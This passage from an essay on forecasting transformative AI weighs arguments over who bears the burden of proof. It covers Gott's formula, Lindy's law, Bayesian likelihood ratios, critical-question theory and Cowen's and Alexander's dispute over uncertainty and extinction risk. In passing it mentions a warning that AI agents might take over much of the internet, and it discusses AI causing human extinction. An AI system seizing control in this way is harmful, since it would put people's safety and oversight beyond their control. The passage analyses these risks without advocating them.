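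Under Gott's formula, a longer wait for AGI makes its arrival soon less likely, while a longer trend in AI ability makes further progress more likely. The formula gives a seven-year-old trend a 70% chance of continuing for the next three years, and a 70-year wait for AGI a 4% chance of ending in that time. The figures are consistent, since AI could improve for three more years without becoming AGI. But a forecaster who quotes only the 70% and a critic who quotes only the 4% will each seem to be defending the default expectation.

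A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to Davidson's report, called the method useless because a "first trial" of building AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson answers that the trials are a convenient way to get a spread of probabilities over how much time or effort AGI will take, and needn't be real. He argues that a different method with similar inputs would give similar results. That seems right, but the inputs are still just as subjective, as Davidson admits.

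Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI had come to AGI, so his 8% was never meant as a complete forecast. Since 2021, the time horizon has grown from seconds to about a working week. A figure like his is more useful as a starting point for the fallback probability. In the earlier example, changing the fallback from 20% to 2% would lower the overall forecast from 50% to 43%, though 2% is probably too low for anyone who has followed AI since 2021.

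### "AGI needs a new paradigm"

Many sceptics argue that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's chatbots, can never become AGI, and that AGI must be far off because it will need a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but denies that it must therefore be far off. He lists the main discoveries that led to current models and applies Lindy's law to two of them, deep learning and the transformer. The table gives his dates, and its last two columns extend the calculation to the whole list using Gott's formula.

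| Discovery | Date | Median wait for another as big | Chance of one within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | About 70 years | 4% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) | 1967 | 59 years | 5% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | 16% |
| Transformer, the design that LLMs use | 2017 | 9 years | 25% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings | 2022 | 4 years | 43% |
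| Models that reason step by step before answering | 2024 | 2 years | 60% |

Prominent sceptics such as Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun mostly think the field went wrong with LLMs, so the missing discovery would be about as big as the transformer or deep learning. Alexander gives a 25% chance of a discovery that big within three to five years. If he is right, a sceptic can't use the need for a new paradigm to rule out AGI around 2030.

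Alexander also answers two objections. The first is that the easy discoveries have gone, so the next will take longer. He replies that the number of researchers has grown enormously, and that AI will soon add to it. The second is that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. He replies that companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. If LLMs stop improving, he expects the companies to try out ideas they already have and resume progress from the same level after a few months.

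His 25% uses only the time since the last big discovery, although his list also includes the earlier gaps. The list has three discoveries at least as big as the transformer in the roughly 70 years after neural networks. At that steady rate, the chance of another within three years is 12%, about half his figure. The much larger number of researchers now is a good reason to go above 12%, but that reason doesn't come from Lindy's law.

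The best reply to Alexander is that AGI may need one particular discovery, and the next big discovery may be a different one. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten took the researcher Steven Byrnes to have shown that a system that learns by imitation can't become a continual learner, meaning one that keeps acquiring skills on the job as people do. Byrnes also believes that further training couldn't turn an LLM into a continual learner, but says his argument isn't about that. Another commenter objected that LLMs now learn by trial and error as well as by imitation, and that companies would work harder on continual learning if their present methods began to fail. The two commenters eventually agreed that current models lack the right architecture, but still disagreed about how much that matters.

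The first commenter also took from Byrnes the idea that nobody can predict how long the problem will take to solve. This uncertainty is a reason to spread probability over many dates, including near ones, so it doesn't support saying "far off".

Suppose a forecaster would give AGI a 50% chance by 2031 if LLMs are enough, and thinks it 60% likely that they aren't. By Gott's formula, a discovery as big as the transformer has a 36% chance of arriving within five years. Allow a one in three chance that it is the right discovery and that companies turn it into AGI in time. The forecast becomes

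$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.36 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.27$

The objection has cut the forecast nearly in half, to 27%. Of that, 20 points come from the possibility that no new paradigm is needed, so a sceptic who wants to lower the forecast further will gain more by showing that LLMs can't become AGI than by arguing that new paradigms take a long time.

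## Who has to prove what, and with what support

A sceptic may reply that showing this is not their job, because the forecaster made the claim and should prove it. The forecaster may reply that AI's progress is obvious, and that people who expect it to stop should explain why. Each side is assigning the other the burden of proof, which is the duty to give reasons for a claim or lose the point. The law settles who has this burden in a trial, but nothing settles it for AI forecasts, so each side has to argue that the burden belongs to the other.

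### Extraordinary claims

The usual reason for putting the burden of proof on the forecaster is that the claim is extraordinary. Williams calls this "default scepticism". He argues that crazy things rarely happen, and that the superintelligence perspective needs extraordinary evidence because it predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* applies the principle to a September 2026 warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

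Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a claim needs:

$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$

Here $H$ is the claim and $E$ the evidence. The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster starts from 4%, the chance that Gott's formula gave for AGI arriving within three years, and wants to justify the 70% in the invented forecast. The likelihood ratio has to be

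$\frac{0.7 / 0.3}{0.04 / 0.96} = 56$

Three independent pieces of evidence, each four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would be enough, since together they would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. None of the three would look extraordinary alone. People likewise believe a newspaper's report of the winning lottery numbers, although the odds against those numbers were millions to one, because a misprint would almost never produce exactly that set. Independent evidence is hard for an AI forecaster to find, since so much of the evidence comes from coding. But an Automated Coder is a smaller advance than AGI, so 4% is a low starting probability for it.

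The Homeland Security News Wire article takes its model of good practice from 1942, when scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the atmosphere would dissipate it. The reactions couldn't, and the first test went ahead three years later. This is a good model, but it fits the slogan badly, because the scientists didn't wait for extraordinary evidence that the atmosphere would burn. A plausible mechanism was enough reason to do the calculations, since they were going to set off the bomb.

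Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, spell out what they think someone who expects AGI soon has to establish:

1. Intelligence without biology is possible, and people could recognise it.
2. The historical process stays much the same over the long term.
3. Technology will keep progressing exponentially.

People who call the outcome inevitable must also be certain of all three, which Fisher and Severini think takes something closer to faith than to science. Fisher and Severini's history of such predictions gives some grounds for suspicion. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to progress in general, which he expected to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was certain that machines would bring about a "Singularity" (a change too great to see beyond),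 but he thought that nobody could yet predict how, and that the "how" wasn't important.

Nobody can prove inevitability, but a forecast of a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by early 2029 needs much less support. It doesn't require a theory of intelligence, because a company can see for itself whether it still needs its programmers. Nor does it require claims about long-run history or technology in general. It requires only a narrower version of the third premise, that one measured trend will probably last for about nine more doublings.

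Fisher and Severini apply the same scrutiny to sceptics who fit S-curves to everything. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who has fitted many such curves, projected that internet use would level off at about 72%. In the United States, use has since reached about 92% and is still rising. Modis had called the projection notional, but anyone who relies on a curve like his is making a forecast and needs to defend it.

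Some critics question motives instead. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls people with fears about AI "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". A motive may be a reason to check someone's figures more carefully, but it doesn't determine who has the burden of proof.

### Karnofsky's case that the claim is less extraordinary than it looks

How much evidence a forecast needs depends on the starting probability, and Karnofsky argues in *Forecasting transformative AI* that this should be higher than most people's first reaction implies. Writing in 2021, he gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. When people find this too wild, he suggests, they usually have in mind some simple fact that makes it look unlikely. For example, a founder's claim that their startup will be the next Google looks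 unlikely because there are perhaps millions of startups and almost none become anything like Google. Karnofsky looks for similar facts about AI and asks how low a probability each one justifies.

The most damaging objection is based on the number of centuries. Karnofsky gives a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important one, because of what AI might do in it. Humans have already lived through 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a given century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

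He replies that a future of billions of years would also put us among the earliest people ever to live, and so make us more likely than most to live through a turning point. If there is a 10% chance of humanity founding a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years, the chance averages about 1 in 1,000 per century. He adds that the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier ones combined, which suggests this isn't an average century.

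Researchers have also been trying to build AGI for decades without success. The starting probabilities based on this fact are Davidson's central estimates. These are as high as they are because the effort is recent and growing fast, so the next few decades will contain a large share of all the work ever done on the problem. The last column of the table uses Bayes' rule to show how strong the rest of the evidence has to be.

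| Claim | Starting probability | Karnofsky's probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2060 | 13% | 50% | 7 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |
| Most important century, if we are early | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 180 |
| Most important century, if all centuries are alike | 1 in 10 million | 15% | 1.8 million |

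Ratios of 7 and 8 are modest. They might even be too high, because Davidson's figures are for AGI, and AI could transform the world without being fully general.

Karnofsky then takes up the objection that the economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, whereas transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year or more. He replies that growth has mostly sped up over thousands of years. One model that extends this acceleration reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but he puts little weight on those dates because the model can't fully accommodate anything as sudden as the industrial revolution. He also answers the complaint that people have always overhyped AI. He says there was only one period of excessive hope for human-level AI, which was at its height from 1956 to 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect for a long time afterward. The boom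 of the early 1980s, he says, was about narrow commercial programs.

This is a convincing defence of Karnofsky's claims, but it gives much less support to forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. He concedes that steady economic growth makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. Nothing else in his argument points specifically to the late 2020s, so support for those dates has to come from recent progress in AI.

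He also distrusts any rule that dismisses all claims of a given type, such as "my cause is hugely important". Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and the rule would lead them to conclude that they don't. This is a good reason not to treat default scepticism as conclusive, but it gives no reason to abandon it as a starting point, which is how Williams uses it.

### Alexander's demands on those who expect the trend to break

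In his Astral Codex Ten post on sigmoids, Scott Alexander instead puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI's abilities will never reach some particular scary level. If they have a model of AI progress, he wants to see it. They should have worked out the obvious inputs, such as data centre growth and the speed of algorithmic progress, and be able to explain where and why they disagree with the AI Futures Project's model. If they treat AI as a black box, he asks why they don't expect what Lindy's law predicts.

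Alexander makes both demands of people who say the trend will stop, so a critic who says only that it might stop doesn't have to meet them.

People can understand part of how AI develops without having a full model of it. An engineer may know how many AI chips the world's factories can produce by 2029 and little else about AI. Alexander describes the forecasters similarly, as people who understand data centres but not why adding computing power keeps working. A critic can also find a mistake in someone else's model without having a better one. If the AI Futures Project had counted the same speedup twice, its forecast would have to change even if the person who noticed had no opinion about 2029.

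Nor is Lindy's law neutral ground, since its answer depends on when one thinks the trend began.

Alexander is right at least that expecting a trend to break is itself a prediction. A critic who expects growth to end before the 80% time horizon reaches 2,000 hours and a forecaster who expects the horizon to get there are both making claims about the next few years. Both must give reasons, whichever view is called the default.

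### Does raising a doubt oblige anyone to answer it?

The remaining critics make no prediction and only ask, "Might the trend stop?" Philosophers of argument, above all Douglas Walton, have studied moves like this. Most everyday arguments support their conclusions without guaranteeing them. A good one creates a presumption, which *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) describes as a status that shifts a burden of proof within the conversation. The listener should then accept the conclusion for now or find something wrong with the argument.

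Walton attached a set of critical questions to each common type of argument to help people find faults. *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument* (Walton and Gordon, 2005) lists six for an appeal to an expert: whether the source is really an expert, whether the subject is within their field, what exactly they said, whether they are honest, whether other experts agree, and whether they had evidence.

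There are two theories of what such a question does. Walton and Godden (2005) explain in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes* that, on the older theory, asking the question is enough to return the burden of proof to the person who made the argument, and the conclusion is suspended until they answer. On a stricter theory, the question has no such effect until the asker supports it with evidence.

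Walton and Gordon argue that each theory is right about some of the questions. Four of the six "do damage just by being asked", because nobody can sensibly appeal to an expert without assuming that the person is an expert and had evidence. The other two, about honesty and about other experts, need support. A lawyer who hints that a witness is lying has to produce some sign of bias, and one who hints that other experts disagree has to say what they said. So a question needs support if it alleges that something has gone wrong, but not if it asks about something the argument already assumes.

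A trend forecast assumes that whatever has driven past growth will keep driving it. METR's chart covers only the past, so it supports a forecast for 2029 only if that assumption holds. The forecaster relies on the assumption, stated or not, so a critic may ask about it without offering evidence. The table sorts some other questions in the same way.

| Question to the forecaster | Does the asker need evidence? | Why |
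|---|---|---|
| Has the time horizon really been doubling every four months? | No | The forecaster states this as a premise |
| Why should the growth last until 2029? | No | The forecast assumes it |
| Would a 2,000-hour horizon be enough to replace programmers? | No | The forecast assumes it |
| Isn't the training data about to run out? | Yes | It alleges a specific obstacle |
| Didn't METR choose tasks that flatter AI? | Yes | It alleges a fault in the measurement |

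Assumptions of this sort often go unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract premises and conclusions from what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76% depended on at least one premise the speaker had left out. The guests stated 95% of their forecasts explicitly but left about a third of their claims about causes unstated. The models had to infer what was missing, so these figures depend partly on interpretation, though human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts. A critic who asks "What will keep the growth going?" is asking about causes, and is therefore likely to be asking about something the forecaster hasn't stated.

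The same words can also be either a request for information or an objection. In an example from Walton and Godden, someone argues that they must take a certain action to reach their goal, and a critic asks whether there is another way. The arguer can reply, "I can't think of one. Can you?" This fully answers a request for information, but if the critic was implying that another way exists, the critic now has to name it.

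The forecaster in the invented example can reply in the same style: "Yes, I give that a 10% chance. Do you have a reason to go higher?" This reply meets the forecaster's burden of proof under the older theory, and under the stricter one the forecaster had no burden to meet. But the reply gives no support for the 10%, and the critic may fairly ask for some, because the forecast assumes that figure too. The forecaster might then cite METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months.

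The critic could ask whether METR might have missed something, then whether the reply might be wrong, and so on forever. Walton and Godden stop this by requiring the critic to show that an answer is unsatisfactory. Saying that METR might be wrong isn't enough. But if the critic points out that METR looked 12 months ahead and the forecast needs more than two years, the forecaster has to find other support for the claim about 2028.

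J. Anthony Blair, another philosopher of argument, goes further and says that some people who resist a strong presumption must believe in an exception for which there is no evidence (quoted in Godden and Walton 2007, *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*). He means those who dispute none of the evidence and can name no exception, but still refuse the conclusion. That would be a serious charge against a critic who rejects a forecast merely because it might be wrong, but it holds only if the presumption is strong. Robert Pinto objects that an argument can fit a respectable pattern without creating any presumption. Adams's extrapolation from coal to the progress of thought fitted the pattern of a trend forecast, but it was not irrational for readers to dismiss it.

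### How much evidence defeats a presumption

Once a critic brings evidence, somebody has to decide how much is enough. Lawyers disagree about this too, and Walton and Gordon illustrate the dispute with the example of a man who fell on a dark stairway and sued the building's owner. The owner said she had posted him a letter warning that the lights were out. The law presumes that a properly addressed and stamped letter arrives. The man said he checked his post every day and never received the letter.

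Under the "bursting bubble" theory, any evidence against a presumption can destroy it, so an addressee's word that a letter didn't arrive is enough for a jury to set aside the presumption that it did. Under the rival theory, named after the legal scholars Morgan and McCormick, the addressee has to show that the letter more likely than not didn't arrive.

Suppose a critic shows that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, as Naam's data from inside the AI companies suggests. On the bursting-bubble theory, the forecaster can no longer say "the trend will continue unless you show otherwise" and has to argue for continued growth from the beginning. On the Morgan–McCormick theory, the forecast stands until the critic shows that growth will probably end too early. But a critic can't win under either theory by saying only "it might not happen", just as the man on the stairs would have lost under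 both if he had said only that letters sometimes go astray.

A jury has to decide whether or not the letter arrived, but forecasters can lower a probability from 70% to 60% on evidence that would be too weak under one legal theory and more than enough under the other.

### Unproved and unrefuted

Someone who fails to meet a burden of proof isn't necessarily wrong, though it is tempting to think so. A critic who says that nobody has proved transformative AI is coming, so it isn't, is arguing from ignorance. So is a forecaster who says that nobody has found anything that would stop it, so it is coming.

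Missing proof counts against a claim only if a true claim of that kind would probably have been proved by now. Nobody in 2026 could prove that transformative AI will arrive in 2029, whether or not it will. The lack of proof is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should not change.

Failing to find an obstacle can be real evidence, depending on how hard people looked. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some obstacle will halt AI progress within a year, and that a search would find such an obstacle 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

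$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8} = 0.09$

If a search would find an existing problem only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that the problem exists from 20% to about 18%. METR's examination of Anthropic provides some evidence because METR looked for problems with access that outsiders lack. A forecast gains very little support from going unrefuted by critics on social media.

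Courts sometimes treat an unproved claim as true. They presume that a person who has been missing for long enough is dead, even without a body, because otherwise the heirs could never settle the estate. The presumption lets people act when a decision can't wait, and it ends if the missing person returns.

### What a forecaster should supply

A forecast needs a defined event before people can argue about it properly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that many experts avoid defining one, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the invented example of a warning that Ruritania's economy may soon face a currency crisis. The warning sounds authoritative, but "currency crisis" is undefined and "soon" has no end date. Tetlock's remedy is an objective measure and a deadline. "AI will soon change everything" lacks both, while the forecast of an Automated Coder by early 2029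 has a deadline and a fairly good measure, though companies might disagree about whether they could do without their engineers.

When an event is too large or too final to wait for, a forecaster can also make forecasts about smaller ones. Tetlock is part of a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which may be informative about the larger ones. A forecaster of transformative AI could likewise publish an estimate of next year's time horizon.

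The forecast should give probabilities for a range of dates and for "never", because a critic can't tell from a single year whether the forecaster has already allowed for a given doubt.

A forecast also needs a model, or at least a set of reasons, behind its numbers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of its two writers predicting an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would ask for their evidence, because a probability alone is no reason to believe them. The essay criticizes estimates of human extinction and approves of numerical forecasts in general, but the point applies to any number that a forecaster can't explain.

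In the essay, the burden of proof also depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who gives odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, but a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast has to justify it to the public, and only the forecaster can supply the justification. Godden and Wells similarly argue in *Burdens of Proposing* that even someone who suggests considering a course of action, without recommending it, has something to prove. So a forecaster who asks a government to act on the 70% has a heavier burden than one who posts it on a blog. A critic who asks the government to rely on continued slow progress is also proposing a policy and has the same burden as the forecaster who asks it to act.

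The forecaster should also point out the weakest assumptions, as the AI Futures Project did when it said it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. This saves critics time and shows them where a little evidence would change the result most.

Finally, readers need the forecaster's full record, including the misses. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who tried to base his predictions on Isaac Newton's ideas. The method didn't work especially well, but Babson built a reputation by heavily advertising the forecasts that succeeded.

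### What an objector should supply

A critic who only wants to understand a forecast can ask questions without having to support a claim. A critic who wants the forecaster to lower the estimate should describe a mechanism, say when or at what level of AI ability it would take effect, estimate how likely it is, and give some idea of what would change their own mind.

Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, does most of this in arguing against runaway self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better successor faster than the last. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. From the best current data, he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a loop, each improvement leads to further improvements $s$ times as large, so the total effect of one initial gain is

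$1 + s + s^2 + s^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - s}$

as long as $s$ is below 1. The loop sustains itself when $s$ reaches 1. If it is five to ten times too weak, $s$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11–25% to the original gain. Naam's own model is more detailed, but even this version shows how a forecaster could answer him, by measuring the feedback and finding it much closer to 1. He says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data is needed.

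Marcus offers a simpler test. He points out that METR's chart doesn't show that an AI model could watch a two-hour Hollywood film that nobody has seen before and discuss the main plot points sensibly. A critic who says "it can't do that, and I'll reconsider when it can" has given the other side a specific claim to disprove. But the test has to matter to the forecast, and an AI could fail this one and still replace a company's programmers.

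Objectors also have track records. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker of finding it implausible, at each new generation of GPT models since 2019, that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. Pinker might well dispute this summary, which comes from an angry opponent, but the standard behind it is fair. Someone who raised the same doubt about several earlier models should explain why it is more likely to be right this time.

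### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes has an objection that meets most of these standards. He thinks that LLMs may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others, which matter so much that LLMs will never become transformative AI. He compares LLMs to chess engines. The 2026 version of Stockfish easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, and there is no sign of a plateau, yet nobody expects a chess engine to take over the world.

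The mechanism Byrnes proposes is that reinforcement learning is central to the human brain, whereas LLMs got most of their ability from imitating text. He also points to flexible planning at several levels at once, which researchers have long known to be important in people but have never got to work well in AI. He wrote this in 2023, when reinforcement learning was little more than a final step in training LLMs. Companies have since made it a much larger part of training, which weakens the contrast. In June 2026 he said that he basically stood by the argument, except that he should not have called it a prediction that LLMs would "plateau".

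The objection is compatible with every point on METR's chart, and with an Automated Coder in 2029, if programming turns out to be like chess. It bears on forecasts of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which has to be good at virtually everything. In a reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that LLMs still seem to turn extra computing power into better results. A chess engine might do the same, so the reply works only if the better results extend to the skills that Byrnes has in mind.

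Byrnes is also careful about dates. In 2023 he was confident that transformative AI wouldn't arrive that year, thought it probably wouldn't arrive in 2024, and was less sure about each later year. He wrote that ten or twenty years is more than enough time to invent a new technique and scale it up. He concludes only that transformative AI will probably come from something other than an LLM, not that it is far away.

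Byrnes is less forthcoming about probabilities, saying that he gives "pretty low weight" to LLMs getting there. He also withholds some of his reasons, because he fears that publishing ideas about what LLMs lack would help companies build dangerous AI sooner. That is a respectable motive, but readers can't check a mechanism they haven't seen, and should give it less weight than Byrnes does. They can still test its predictions. Another doubling of the time horizon would be almost no evidence against him, but it would be strong evidence if an LLM with no new kind of learning algorithm were deployed at a company, learned an unfamiliar job over several months and ended up doing it as well as an experienced employee.

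## Whether uncertainty is a reason not to worry

Whether to act on a risk depends on how bad the outcome would be, not only on how likely it is. A 5% chance of a crash is an excellent reason not to board a plane, even though the same chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic. People who say that nobody can know what AI will do often conclude that it is too soon to slow AI down or to spend heavily on making it safe, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify that conclusion.

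### Tyler Cowen's agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, made a well-known argument of this kind in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He was writing about existential risk, the danger that something kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody is good at predicting the medium- or long-term effects of a radical technology. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring.
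2. AI is a radical technology.
3. So every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is unlikely, and the right attitude is "radical agnosticism".
4. Most living Americans have known only physical safety and slow technological change. That period is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.
5. AI offers immense benefits, and if America waits, China may take the lead.
6. So America should go ahead.

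Cowen expects AI to cause great upheaval and doesn't claim that it is harmless. He points out that the printing press helped bring about the scientific revolution but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and has funded some of it. But he rejects both debating extinction on the worriers' terms and slowing AI development because of that risk. According to the episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

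### Alexander's alien starship

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He said that people had made the same mistake about AI timelines for years, when their uncertainty about the date should have left them open to AI arriving soon. He couldn't tell what the best version of Cowen's inference was, so he tested three versions on a case in which astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

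Perhaps Cowen means that things hardly ever wipe out humanity, so the chance stays very low until someone produces strong evidence. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and Alexander thinks the same is true of AI smarter than people. One could arrive at about 0% by counting a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, or at about 100% by counting the dozen or so times a more intelligent species of human ancestor replaced an earlier one.

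Neither count is a good guide to the danger. The first count is of past inventions, and by Laplace's rule, a hundred harmless ones still leave a 1 in 102 chance that the next is fatal. That is a lot when the outcome is extinction. This count also could never include a fatal invention, because nobody would have survived to record it. The second count exaggerates the danger, because when one population slowly evolves into another, the newcomers haven't killed anyone.

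A long list of possible outcomes doesn't make extinction unlikely, because the outcomes needn't be equally likely. Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant can also be read as claiming that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders who want uranium, or colonists on their way to Venus. If each possibility counted equally, anyone could lower the estimated danger by inventing more kinds of friendly alien.

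Unlikely scenarios can also add up. If a hundred scenarios have a 1% chance each, and everyone dies in thirty of them, the chance of extinction is 30%. So even if every specific scenario is unlikely, as Cowen says, extinction may not be.

On the third reading, a danger that nobody can prove has a probability of zero, which is an argument from ignorance. Alexander compares it to early assurances that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people, made before anyone had done a study. Similarly, nobody would conclude that the starship was safe just because nobody could prove it was hostile.

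Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, and complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5–10% or 1%. He also uses his rule that total uncertainty about a claim, such as one about made-up "bloxors", means a probability of 50%. This is the weakest part of his reply, because people know more about AI than about bloxors. Cowen could reasonably give a much lower figure, but he needs a reason for it other than his uncertainty.

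### What Cowen can say in reply

The starship example is a good answer to "it will be fine", but Cowen concludes that people should go ahead, and he has other arguments for that.

Cowen thinks that the longer people debate the future, the gloomier they get and the more they believe they can foresee it, because destruction is easy to describe, whereas nobody can describe in advance how a complicated society will hold together. Alexander quotes this passage without answering it. If Cowen is right, a persuasive story of doom is weak evidence. Suppose that clever people would produce one 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 80% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, hearing the story should raise a 10% estimate only to 11%. But this gives no reason to lower the estimate below 10%.

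Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) noticed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse, which fits Cowen's suspicion. He thinks it can be reasonable to give a newly described risk a probability of something like 10% at first. Perhaps research then lowers the estimate for a risk such as asteroids, while the estimate for a risk that nobody can analyse stays the same. The estimate for AI might then be too high, or the danger might be real but hard to study.

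Cowen also imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely. He replies that the stable period is ending, so people face radical uncertainty whether or not they build AI. This is a good answer, because a decision depends on the difference between the options. Suppose that humanity has a 6% chance of dying out this century from other causes, and that AI would halve that risk. If AI adds a 2% risk of its own, going ahead is safer, with a total risk of 4.9%, but if it adds 10%, the total rises to 12.7%. Going ahead is safer only if AI's own risk is below about 3%, and someone who is radically agnostic can't say whether it is.

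But Cowen expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of medium-term forecast he says nobody makes well.

The record of past technologies is a stronger argument for not worrying. Almost anyone would choose to have fire and the printing press again, and a society that banned every invention with unforeseeable effects would have stayed poor. But if nobody in 1450 could foresee the effects of the printing press, nobody could have known they would be good. Societies also recovered from the harm that fire and the press did, but they could not recover from extinction.

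### When wider uncertainty means more expected harm

Sometimes uncertainty is a reason to worry more. Suppose that harm is the square of severity, so that doubling the severity quadruples the harm. A severity that is sure to be 2 costs 4. An even chance of 0 or 4 has the same average severity, but its expected cost is

$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4^2 = 8$

For any uncertain severity $X$, the expected harm is

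$E[X^2] = (E[X])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X)$

If average severity stays the same, expected harm therefore rises by exactly as much as the variance. The harm function is strictly convex, meaning that it gets steeper as severity rises. By Jensen's inequality, expected harm under uncertainty is greater than the harm at the average severity for every such function.

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, argued against people who cite uncertainty as a reason not to cut emissions. They simulated climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. They kept its average at 3°C, widened the spread, and assumed damage equals the square of the warming.

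| | Standard deviation 0.5°C | Standard deviation 2.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than 2°C | 0.9% | 42.5% |
| Chance of more than 5°C | 0.06% | 14.5% |
| Expected damage (arbitrary units) | 9.27 | 14.83 |

A critic of climate policy could stress that the wider spread makes mild warming much more likely, but the extra damage in the hottest cases outweighs the damage avoided in the mild ones.

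The result requires a convex harm function and a fixed average severity. If harm were the square root of severity, a certain severity of 2 would produce a harm of 1.4, while an even chance of 0 or 4 would produce an expected harm of only 1. Even on a convex curve, expected harm can fall if the doubt lowers the average. If harm is the square of severity, a 90% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of 4 produce an expected harm of 1.6, compared with 4 for a certain severity of 2. Lewandowsky and colleagues have good grounds for assuming convexity, since climate damage accelerates with warming across economic models. They hold the average fixed to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of a higher or lower best estimate.

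Narrowing the uncertainty through research doesn't lower expected harm on average, though they also conclude that it will. Suppose research reveals whether the severity will be 0 or 4, which are equally likely. Expected harm then either falls from 8 to 0 or rises to 16, so the average is still 8. Research reduces the harm only if people act on what they learn.

Whether this applies to AI depends on what is uncertain. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so its expected harm is its probability times the loss. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, the expected harm is the same as for a known risk of 10%.

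Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive can increase the expected harm. Suppose that safety measures will be ready in 2034, and that harm is the square of the number of years by which transformative AI arrives before then. If it is certain to arrive in 2034, there is no harm. If it is equally likely to arrive in 2029 or 2039, the average date is the same, but the expected harm is half of 25, or 12.5. A critic who says "nobody knows when" but leaves the average at 2034 has therefore given a reason to prepare faster, while one who shows that the chance of arrival in 2029 is 25% rather than 50% has reduced the expected harm to 6.25.

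### Chappell's minimal argument for caution

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell tries to make a case for caution with as few assumptions as possible in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. In outline:

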